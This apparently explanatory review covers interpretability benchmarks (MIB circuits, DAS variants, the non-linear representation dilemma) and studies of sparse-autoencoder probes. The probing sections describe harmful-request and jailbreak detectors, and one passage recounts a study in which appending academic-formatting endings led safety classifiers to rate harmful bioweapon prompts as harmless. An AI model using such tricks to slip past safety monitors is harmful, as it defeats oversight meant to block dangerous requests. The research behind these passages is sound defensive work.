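The circuit track treats the whole model as a graph, rather than looking for a variable inside one activation. The nodes are attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) and MLPs (parts that process each token separately). An edge is the contribution of one node's output to another node's input. A circuit is a subset of this graph, and a good one can do the task without the rest of the graph.

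To test a circuit, MIB replaces the activations outside it with those from the counterfactual prompt. In the IOI example, the answer to the counterfactual prompt is Tom, so the rest of the model pushes the output towards Tom. If the circuit contains the components that produce the correct answer, the output should still be Anna.

The measure $m$ is the difference between the scores (logits) that the model gives the two names. For a circuit $C$, the full model $N$ and the empty circuit $\emptyset$, in which every component has its counterfactual value, faithfulness is

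$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Suppose the full model scores Anna 4 higher than Tom, and the empty circuit scores Tom 4 higher than Anna, so that $m(\emptyset) = -4$. A circuit that scores Anna 2 higher than Tom has a faithfulness of (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75, and one that scores Anna 6 higher has a faithfulness of 1.25.

Values above 1 are possible because some components make the right answer less likely. In GPT-2, for instance, earlier researchers had found attention heads that lower the score of the correct name. A circuit without those heads favours Anna more strongly than the full model does.

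Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges. MIB plots their faithfulness against size and computes two scores from the curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 1.25 at every size would get a CPR of 1.25 and a CMD of 0.25. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 1 at every size would get a worse CPR of 1 but a perfect CMD of 0.

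CMD is a better guide than CPR to whether a circuit correctly describes the model's computation, because it favors circuits that behave like the model, including its flaws. A circuit can score well on CPR by doing the task better than the model does.

Random circuits get a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75 on the four language models. A curve that stays at zero until the circuit includes half the model, then rises in a straight line to 1, would have a CMD of 0.75 and a CPR of 0.25. CMD and CPR are both areas, and they put most of the weight on large circuits. Seven of the nine circuit sizes are 10% or less, but they cover only a tenth of the horizontal axis, so a method could find excellent tiny circuits and get little credit.

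### Attribution patching, with and without integrated gradients

Activation patching tests an edge's importance directly, by giving the edge its counterfactual value, running the model and measuring how much $m$ changes. This takes a separate run for every edge, and even a small model has thousands of edges.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all of these changes at once. If an edge carries the value $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the counterfactual, its score is

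$$\text{score} = (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The gradient is the slope of $m$ at $a$, and the formula assumes that this slope stays the same all the way to $a'$. One backward pass gives the gradients for every edge. The method is called edge attribution patching (EAP) when it is applied to edges.

The assumption fails when the model's response levels off. Suppose $m$ rises from 0 to 1 as $a$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, and that an edge has $a = 3$ on the original prompt and $a' = 0$ on the counterfactual. Patching the edge lowers $m$ from 1 to 0, a change of −1. But the slope at $a = 3$ is zero, so attribution patching gives the edge a score of −3 × 0 = 0, as if the edge had no effect.

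Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the slope along the path from the original to the counterfactual:

$$\text{score} = (a' - a)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{k/K}$$

The subscript means that the gradient is taken at a point $k/K$ of the way along the path. In the example, the slope is 1 on a third of the path and 0 on the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the score is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is correct. EAP-IG-inputs, the variant that does best overall on the benchmark, moves the input embeddings along the path, and the activations change as a result. Another variant, EAP-IG-activations, moves the activations themselves. Both need several passes, while plain attribution patching needs one.

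### What the circuit track found

The table compares plain attribution patching with EAP-IG-inputs on eight of the 11 combinations of task and language model that Arad and colleagues list.

| Task and model | CPR, plain | CPR, integrated gradients | CMD, plain | CMD, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
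| IOI, Gemma-2 | 1.29 | 3.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.85 | 2.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| ARC easy, Gemma-2 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Integrated gradients raise CPR over plain attribution patching in all 11 cases, from an average of 0.93 to 1.56. On CMD, the newer method wins four times, ties four times and loses three times, though on most tasks plain attribution patching already scored so close to zero that there was little room to improve. The newer method is clearly better at finding components that help with the task, but it is much less clear whether it gives a truer picture of what the model does.

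Some CPR figures are odd as descriptions of a model. Faithfulness measures the change from the empty circuit's preference, so a CPR of 3.20 on Gemma-2 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits moved the preference towards the right name about three times as far as the full model does.

Changing the value an edge is set to improved CMD more than adding integrated gradients did. One version of attribution patching estimates the effect of setting an edge to its average value over many prompts, and another estimates the effect of setting it to its counterfactual value. Switching from the average to the counterfactual value improved CMD in all 11 cases and cut the mean from 0.19 to 0.08. Adding integrated gradients then cut it to 0.07. MIB tests circuits with counterfactual values, so the improvement from switching comes partly from estimating exactly what the benchmark measures, much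 like DAS's advantage on RAVEL.

Activation patching on single edges, the exact method, doesn't always win either. It was feasible for only three combinations of model and task. It beat EAP-IG-inputs on GPT-2's IOI circuits, with a CPR of 2.30 against 1.85, but lost on Qwen's IOI (1.21 against 1.63) and MCQA (0.85 against 1.16). It probably lost because it measures the effect of one edge while the rest of the model runs normally, whereas the benchmark replaces most of the model at once.

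Scoring whole nodes instead of edges takes less compute but usually gives much worse results. On IOI, node-level attribution patching got a CPR of 0.26 to 0.30 on the four models, barely above the 0.25 that a useless circuit gets. But node-level scoring with integrated gradients had the best score on MCQA with Llama, 1.87 compared with 1.05 for edges.

Mueller and colleagues think the benchmark's results justify more confidence that the field has made real progress. That seems fair for circuits, at least on CPR, and every serious method beats random circuits by a wide margin on CMD. In the variable track, the evidence for progress comes from DAS, which beats a mask on neurons that uses the same kind of supervision. Sparse autoencoders, the newest idea in that track, provide no further evidence of progress.

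### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, turned MIB into an open competition in 2025. Under the rules on its *Shared Task* page, the organisers scored entries on the private test set and posted results on a public leaderboard. Only three teams entered the circuit track, submitting eight methods in total, and only one team entered the variable track, submitting two.

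In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods for finding circuits. They averaged the edge scores from plain attribution patching and its two integrated-gradient variants. They also used the EAP-IG-inputs scores to initialize edge pruning, a slower method that learns a mask over the edges by gradient descent. Their best entry averaged all four sets of scores.

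| Private test set | EAP-IG-inputs | Combined method |
|---|---|---|
| CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | 1.89 | 2.43 |
| CPR: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 1.73 | 1.88 |
| CPR: MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 1.15 | 1.19 |
| CPR: average | 1.59 | 1.83 |
| CMD: average | 0.03 | 0.03 |

About three quarters of the CPR gain comes from GPT-2's IOI circuits, and CMD didn't improve. The combination also needed 1,000 training steps for each model-task pair, plus a search over settings. Averaging the three attribution methods without edge pruning raised CPR on IOI but lowered it from 1.15 to 0.79 on MCQA.

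Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the edge scores from EAP-IG and changed how to pick edges from them. Their team included two of the organisers. Some edges look helpful on one sample of the training data and harmful on another. Over 10 samples, this happened to 9.1% of edges for GPT-2 on IOI and 6.5% for Qwen on MCQA. They therefore resampled the data and kept only edges whose scores had a stable sign. For CMD, they required a minimum share of helpful edges in the circuit. They also replaced the usual greedy search, which works backward from the output and adds the best edge at each step, with an integer program that maximises the circuit's total score.

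Nikankin and colleagues call the improvement in faithfulness modest. On the public test set, CPR rose from 2.49 to 2.51 for GPT-2 on IOI and from 2.27 to 2.51 for Qwen, but fell from 5.62 to 5.45 for Gemma-2. The integer program was much better than the greedy search at finding circuits with a high total score, but those circuits were hardly more faithful. This suggests that the bottleneck is the edge scores rather than the search method.

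When they reran the ordinary greedy method on GPT-2's IOI task, they measured a CPR of 2.49, compared with the 1.85 that Mueller and colleagues had published. For Gemma-2 the figures were 5.62 and 3.20. Mondorf and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the published baselines precisely. The GPT-2 difference of 0.64 between two runs of what should be the same method is larger than the 0.54 that the best combined entry gained on this task. Comparisons across papers are therefore close to useless here, and a claim of improvement needs scores from the same evaluation.

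The private test set allows a comparison between the entry from Nikankin and colleagues and the baseline listed by Mondorf and colleagues on three combinations of model and task. The entry matched the baseline on IOI with GPT-2, where both had a CPR of 1.89. It scored slightly lower than the baseline on IOI with Qwen (1.71 against 1.73) and further below it on MCQA with Qwen (1.04 against 1.15).

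The third team, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), scored complete paths from input to output instead of single edges in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. On the IOI task with GPT-2, their method did well, scoring a CPR of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02. On the same task with Qwen, its CPR was 0.35 and its CMD was 0.57, not far from random. They called for larger experiments to distinguish the two approaches they had compared.

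Arad and colleagues call the gains notable but see no clear winner, since the best method depends on the score used. They didn't measure how much computation each method needs, so the scores don't reflect whether an entry takes minutes or hours of extra training.

### A large gain for variables

The one team in the variable track changed how DAS learns its directions. One of its methods adds a small neural network during training:

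$$h = \text{GeLU}(W_u x), \qquad \hat{x} = \tanh(W_d h)$$

Here $x$ holds the features, $W_u$ and $W_d$ are learned matrices, and GeLU and tanh are non-linear functions. The other method, the orthogonal version, omits the network and applies only tanh. The idea is to let the featurizer combine features that no single direction separates.

| Variable, Llama-3.1 | DAS | Orthogonal with tanh | With small network |
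|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| RAVEL country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| RAVEL language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Answer position | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Answer letter | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| Carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

On RAVEL, both methods score 8 to 12 points higher than DAS, averaged across layers. That gain is larger than the gap between DAS and neurons, and much larger than any difference in the circuit track. The gains on MCQA are small, and there is no gain on the carry variable. The network performs almost the same as tanh alone, so the gain doesn't require much expressive power.

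### When a flexible map finds too much

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* had raised an objection to non-linear featurizers a few months earlier. DAS can only rotate the activation, so it can find a variable only if the model represents it along some set of directions. A sufficiently flexible non-linear map doesn't have this limit. The paper proves that, under five assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, there is an invertible map that makes the network appear to carry out the algorithm, with every swap succeeding.

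The most important assumption is that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost. Equally important is that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that would produce it. The other three assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that the network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order, and that the network solves the task.

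In the carry example, if the activation still encodes both numbers, a flexible map can compute the carry from them and store it in its own coordinate, even if the model never computes a carry. After the swap, the inverse map must produce an activation that makes the model answer 48. One exists by assumption, and the map can send the edited coordinates to it, so the model only reads out a sum that the featurizer computed.

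The experiments in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* show that training can find such a map on some tasks, which the proof that one exists doesn't establish. One set of experiments tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on IOI. The hypothetical variable was whether the sentence repeats the names in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps aligned all four model sizes with the algorithm, although only the 160-million and 410-million models learn the task. The maps also aligned models with random weights, and did so perfectly.

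The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn IOI at around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer non-linear map, swaps succeeded almost every time throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. With a linear map, the success rate roughly followed how well the model itself did the task, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Restricting the map to be linear therefore helps prevent high scores when there is little to find. It doesn't prevent them completely, because linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn some of the task.

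Flexible maps did fail in two cases. In a small network that compared pairs of vectors, no map scored much above 50% on an algorithm that copies the first input, probably because the map lacked the capacity. On IOI, the learned map failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences, which showed that much of its apparent success was memorisation.

MIB has that kind of test for IOI, where the private prompts contain new names. But nobody entered a featurizer for IOI in the shared task, so the new methods never underwent this test, which was the strongest available.

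It is unclear how far the objection applies to the winning entries. According to Arad and colleagues, the small network is active only during training. If the featurizer that the benchmark scores is then a plain rotation, it is no more able than DAS to create a variable that the model doesn't use, and the gain on RAVEL would come from better training. If some non-linearity remains at test time, the scores could partly reflect what the featurizer learned about cities. Arad and colleagues cite the objection and ask for more controls before concluding that the methods isolate variables the model uses. One obvious control would be to run the same training on a copy of Llama-3.1 with random weights.

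The carry result is weak evidence against the worst case. A featurizer that could do the addition itself should have scored close to 100 on the carry, but the tanh version did no better than DAS. The version with the small network, which has more capacity to do the addition, has no score on that variable. The leaderboard is still open, so a later entry could add one.

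## Probing tests: classifying text from a model's activations

RAVEL and MIB test whether part of an activation controls a model's output. Probing is easier because it only requires detecting from an activation whether a text has some property, such as being spam or asking for help with a crime. Probes are also one of the more practical uses of a model's internals, because a developer can run one on every message with very little compute.

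An ordinary linear probe on Gemma-2-9B fits a weight to each of 3,584 activation coordinates. With only 20 labelled examples, many directions separate the positives from the negatives perfectly but fail on new text. If a sparse autoencoder has a latent that matches the concept, a classifier built on that latent only has to fit one weight and a threshold, so 20 examples may be enough. It also has less freedom to fit mislabelled examples. If the latent represents the concept itself, the classifier should keep working when the language or style of the text changes.

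The latents contain no information that the activation lacks, so they can only help by making the right classifier easier to find. Kantamneni, Engels and their co-authors therefore focused on conditions in which that classifier is hard to find.

### The 113-dataset study

In a study presented at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. These range from easy ones, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room" or whether a named athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one statement logically follows from another. The prompts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long. The main tests use only the last token's activation from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the layer where the baselines did best.

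For each task, the researchers kept the $k$ autoencoder latents whose average values differed most between the positive and negative training examples. They then fitted a logistic regression to those latents, with an L1 penalty that pushes weak weights to zero. They used $k$ = 16 and $k$ = 128, and Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents.

In their first comparison of autoencoders, the number of latents in the dictionary hardly mattered, but autoencoders with more latents active per token made better probes. Using more latents in the probe also helped on almost every dataset. This counts slightly against the hypothesis, because extra latents should add little if each concept has its own. On some tasks, though, one latent was nearly enough. The best single latent scored an AUROC of 0.999 for "living room", 0.968 for fake news and 0.943 for basketball players.

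The baselines were five classifiers trained on the original activations: logistic regression (the ordinary linear probe), logistic regression on the activations' principal components, nearest neighbours (which labels a text by its most similar training examples), XGBoost (which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees), and a small neural network. Each had ten possible settings.

### The quiver of arrows

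With this many classifiers, it is easy to find some SAE probe that beats some baseline on the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues instead asked what a practitioner would gain from adding SAE probes to the other methods. In their procedure, the practitioner picks the method with the best score on validation data and uses it on the test data. They ran this procedure with and without SAE probes and compared the test scores. They call the set of methods a quiver and each method an arrow.

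The numbers below are invented, for a task such as recognising front-page headlines.

| Method (invented numbers) | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Principal components, then regression | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| XGBoost | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| SAE probe, 16 latents | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| SAE probe, 128 latents | 0.86 | 0.81 |

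Without SAE probes, the practitioner picks logistic regression, which scores 0.84 on the validation data and 0.83 on the test data. When SAE probes are added, the practitioner switches to the probe with 128 latents because it scores 0.86 on the validation data, but it scores only 0.81 on the test data, so adding SAE probes lowers the test score by 0.02. If that probe had scored 0.82 on the validation data, the practitioner would have kept logistic regression and the test score would not have changed. The neural network has the best test score, but the practitioner could not have known this when choosing a probe.

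In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), Kantamneni and Engels write that SAE probes at first seemed to beat the baselines on some very noisy datasets, but that the advantage disappeared once they stopped picking the best method by its test score.

Under standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the rule picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The average could hardly have changed much, because performance on the other 99 tasks stayed the same. A gain of 0.03 on each of the 14 tasks would have raised it by less than 0.004.

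Many of the tasks also left little room for improvement. The paper lists individual scores for 46 datasets, and on 21 of them logistic regression on the last token already reaches an AUROC of at least 0.99. Some datasets have flaws that make them too easy. One latent, labelled as responding to mathematical or programming notation, scored about 0.99 on three news-topic tasks, apparently because it tracked the length of the text.

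The rule could also be slightly unfair to SAE probes, because the quiver included several of them and each added another chance of a lucky validation score. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but when they compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, the SAE probe still did worse.

### Four harder regimes

The harder conditions are a better test of the hypothesis, because the baselines no longer come so close to a perfect score.

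| Regime | What they varied | How they compared | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver rule | No gain from adding SAE probes |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver rule | No gain |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe worse |
| Shifted data | 8 tasks with altered test texts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe worse |

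The quiver rule needs validation data that resemble the test data. The two differ when the validation labels are wrong or the test texts are of a new kind, so the last two rows compare the methods directly.

When data was scarce, SAE probes didn't raise the average, even though the rule picked them for as many as 40 datasets. With so few examples, several methods often had a perfect validation score, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the SAE probe. SAE probes may have failed to help partly because the method has to choose its 16 or 128 latents from many thousands using the same few examples, so it can pick latents that separate those examples only by chance.

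For the shifted data, the researchers translated the test texts of three tasks into other languages. Three more tasks used altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and two used existing, harder versions of the originals. In one case, the AUROC of the "living room" latent fell from 0.999 to 0.64 when the test texts were in French. The researchers had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English and did not activate at all on the French, so it represents an English phrase rather than a kind of room.

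The researchers also tried to repair the probes using the latents' descriptions. OpenAI's o1 model ranked the eight top latents for a task by how relevant their descriptions sounded, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but they judged that it failed on a third. The gains were small compared with what the probes had lost in the shift. The descriptions were also unreliable. For "living room", o1 ranked a latent about laboratory equipment last, but that latent had the best score of the eight on the French texts, 0.648.

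A replication on Llama-3.1-8B, using Llama Scope autoencoders, also found no average gain from SAE probes under standard conditions or with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data, though they did clearly better on a few datasets. The replication left out the shifted data, so the result on shifted data comes from one model and eight tasks.

### Apparent wins that better baselines matched

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a more encouraging result in October 2024, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful questions about biological weapons. On synthetic prompts, classifiers trained on SAE latents matched or slightly beat those trained on raw activations, but they did not on prompts written by people. The researchers asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

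Their method used the whole prompt by taking each latent's highest value across all tokens, which is called max-pooling. This suits latents because most are zero most of the time, so a high value anywhere suggests that the latent's concept came up. They pooled the raw activations in the same way for comparison. But a single coordinate of the residual stream has no particular meaning, so its highest value over a prompt is much less useful to a classifier.

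Kantamneni and colleagues first reproduced the advantage and then built a better baseline. Their attention probe learns two directions, $q$ and $v$. The first decides how much each token matters, and the second scores the tokens:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

If one token in a long prompt mentions a pathogen, the probe can give that token nearly all the weight.

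SAE probes restricted to the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. With max-pooling, they beat the last-token baselines on 19.6%. Adding attention probes to the baselines reduced this to 8.7%. The paper describes a sample of 60 datasets, but its table has only 46 rows, and the three percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 out of 46. The AUROC scores below come from that table. Both SAE columns are for the less sparse of the two autoencoders.

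| Task | Last token, logistic regression | Last token, SAE | Max-pooled SAE | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy tweets | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Physical common sense | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.903 |

Most of the gain on the first three tasks came from using every token. On physical common sense, max-pooling the latents made the probe worse, while the attention probe still did better than a probe on the last token alone. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that pooling with attention might improve both kinds of classifier.

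No simple baseline has yet matched one of Anthropic's results. On prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, the latent classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier. The opposite happened with "living room". Anthropic had trained its autoencoder on data that was 90% biology, which may have given it latents that work across languages for that subject. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't have the dataset, so they couldn't try an attention probe on it.

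A second apparent advantage was finding spurious correlations, accidental differences between the positive and negative examples. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their classifier relied on a latent for academic formatting instructions, which were more common in the harmless training prompts. They wrote three endings that activated this latent, including a request for an abstract of at most 150 words, and added them to 300 harmful prompts. Both classifiers then rated almost all of the prompts harmless. An attack based on the most heavily weighted raw coordinates, which used phrases like "Thanks so much for your help!", was far less effective.

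Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT text. A latent with an AUROC of 0.82 responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. At the suggestion of co-author Neel Nanda, they also ran the logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, and it too responded most strongly to punctuation. Running the probe this way is a stronger baseline than the one in Anthropic's attack, because it uses the probe's whole direction instead of single coordinates.

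Kantamneni and Engels report that the flaws were still considerably easier to find with SAE latents, because public websites already list each latent's description and top examples. They also expect the probe method to miss a spurious feature that is only the second or third most important, since a probe has only one direction to inspect.

The third case involved bad labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and many of those labels were wrong. CoLA counts "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical, for example. The sentences for which logistic regression most confidently predicted the opposite label were also mostly ungrammatical, so the baseline could have revealed the problem too. A vote among three language models on 1,000 sentences differed from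 the labels in 25% of cases. When the dataset's creators had native speakers check it, the speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels.

On the sentences where the vote overturned the label, the single latent did best, a probe on 128 latents came second and logistic regression was well behind. But all three had about the same accuracy on the full set of sentences with corrected labels, so the latent must have done worse than the other two where the original labels were right. Some of its advantage probably comes from being fitted less closely to CoLA's labels, including the wrong ones.

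### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the hypothesis on a single safety task in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (March 2025). The task was to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by a jailbreak, which is text that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training. A request counted as harmful even if the model refused it. They expected a probe on a few latents to generalise better to new jailbreaks, because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental features of the ones it was trained on.

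The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general dataset. Four jailbreaks disguised some of the harmful requests, for example by asking the model to play a character. Other prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The final test used different datasets, two new jailbreaks and two new harmless transformations, such as asking the model to repeat a text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set 1,014 and the final test 3,850. The probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

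The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the final test. A single latent couldn't fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents could, and they also did well on new examples of the same kind, but they were clearly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks and datasets, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The public autoencoders were trained on ordinary text rather than conversations, which might have put them at a disadvantage. Smith and colleagues therefore fine-tuned them on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap. Neither retraining from scratch on chats nor adding harmful prompts to the fine-tuning data made a clear further difference.

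They also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation, so the probe wasn't limited to a few latents. The table shows how much worse this probe performed than one trained on the real activation.

| Autoencoder | Training data | New examples of the same kind | New jailbreaks and datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

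The loss is negligible on familiar data but about 20 times larger on unfamiliar data. The reconstruction therefore keeps enough information to recognise the harmful requests in the training set, but loses some of the information the full probe uses to recognise new ones. The usual tests of reconstruction quality on familiar text wouldn't reveal the larger loss.

The baseline scored 0.999, so an SAE probe had almost no room to do better, and the experiment could only test whether it came close. Smith and colleagues say that coming close would have been encouraging as long as the probe did something different from the baseline. A large gap therefore still counted against SAEs, and the result was one reason the team reduced its work on them.

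SAEs also contributed to the baseline's success. While preparing the data, Smith and colleagues found that one of the best latents for separating the two sources responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the probes. Otherwise, the linear probe would probably have learned these differences and done worse on the new data. They think other methods could also have found the differences, given more time.

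### What the hypothesis assumes about a perfect autoencoder

In a discussion on X about the result, Nanda, who also co-authored the DeepMind work, wrote that a complete and crisp decomposition into concepts should have worked better. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disagreed and later copied the exchange under the post. Marks argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly and completely into understandable concepts might not produce probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiment tests a claim about classifiers in general, that they generalise better when they depend on only a few reasonable concepts.

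Nanda replied that he would have accepted slightly worse performance, but took the large gap to mean either that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts or that harmful intent isn't a single concept for the model. In either case, he argued, the linear probe works on a task people care about and the SAE probe doesn't. He added that he had also changed his view because of several other failures.

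Marks seems right about sparse probes. If harmful intent is a mixture of many concepts, a probe limited to 20 latents would do badly even with a perfect autoencoder. Smith and colleagues list this among their possible explanations and say they are no longer sure that even an optimal SAE should win. But the objection doesn't apply to the probe on reconstructions, which had no limit on the number of latents. A perfect autoencoder would have reconstructed the activation exactly, so that probe's worse performance was due to flaws in the autoencoders they used.

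A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* raised a related problem with the 113-dataset study, which used layer 20 for every task. If the model represents a concept cleanly only at some other layer, a baseline can still combine many weak signals at layer 20, while a probe limited to a few SAE latents can't. Someone replied that this does favour the baselines somewhat, but doubted it would make a big difference. Adding probes from several layers to the set of methods compared would settle the question.

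Marks would prefer a test in which people read the latents' descriptions and decide which ones a classifier may use. These descriptions are the one thing SAE probes have that ordinary probes lack. The attempt to use o1 to drop irrelevant latents was a small version of this test, and its gains were modest. But it covered only three tasks and started from eight latents for each, so it is weak evidence of what a more careful effort could achieve.

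### Later results in favour of SAE probes

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that SAE classifiers often beat two common baselines, a probe on the last token and a classifier based on word counts, at detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text. They used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They summed each latent over all tokens, set it to 1 if the sum exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on the full set of latents. The SAE classifiers scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that were flagged correctly with the share of positive texts found.

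The classifier on latents used information from every token, while the probe on raw activations used only the last token, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the latents from the effect of pooling. Attention probes had exposed the same problem. When Kantamneni and colleagues converted their max-pooled latents to zeros and ones, performance got worse. But they used 128 latents instead of all of them, and maximum values instead of sums, so this wasn't an exact repeat.

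Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) compared the two studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They agree that the choice of baseline matters, but point out that both studies examined pooling, so pooling alone can't explain the disagreement. Finding the cause would require running both methods with the same model, data, latents and classifier.

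The strongest result for SAE probes comes from a commercial product. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a system that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to AI agents run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. For privacy reasons, Goodfire had to train its classifiers on synthetic messages, but Rakuten needed them to work on real ones, in Japanese and English. SAE probes had previously done badly on this kind of shift between training data and the data they are used on.

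Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,768 latents on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and classified every token separately. On real messages, the SAE probes found a larger share of the personal details than probes on raw activations. They also beat attention probes, for which Goodfire had tried many settings and several designs, so this comparison avoids the weak baseline that undermined earlier wins. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

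The probes also did much better than asking the same Llama model to find the personal details, with an F1 of 96% against 51%. But that result supports probes in general rather than SAEs. The strongest baseline was DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task. It matched the SAE probes when a prediction had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat them when covering half was enough. Goodfire favors the probes because a company can add new ones cheaply without retraining a model.

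Goodfire offers several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones. The shift from synthetic to real data may have been larger, its autoencoder had fewer latents relative to the size of the activation, and its task was to label tokens instead of whole prompts. Language may also matter, since on synthetic test data SAE probes beat raw-activation probes in Japanese and in the mixed-language setting but lost to them in English, the language of most earlier tests. But language can't be the whole explanation, because SAE probes generally held up better against wrong labels even in English.

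Goodfire has a commercial interest in the main result, and other researchers can't check it because the real messages are private. The probes also used different classifiers, a random forest for the SAE probe and XGBoost for the raw-activation probe, each chosen because it worked best, though Goodfire included a raw-activation probe with a random forest as well. Still, the result is good evidence that SAE probes can outperform raw-activation probes on some real tasks, though it covers only one.

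### Whether better dictionaries would help

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give a theoretical reason to expect more from sparse methods. If a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, a linear probe can't always separate one concept from the others, even when the model adds the concepts together linearly. They calculate that if 100 of a million possible concepts are active at once, a non-linear method could recover the active ones from about 920 dimensions. A linear method would need about 20,000, while many language models have only a few thousand.

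A sparse autoencoder is non-linear, but its encoder has to guess the latents in a single step. Classical sparse coding instead solves a small optimisation problem for each activation $x$:

$$\min_h \;\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - W h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The columns of $W$ are the dictionary's directions, and $h$ holds the strength of each. The method alternates between finding $h$ for each activation and improving $W$.

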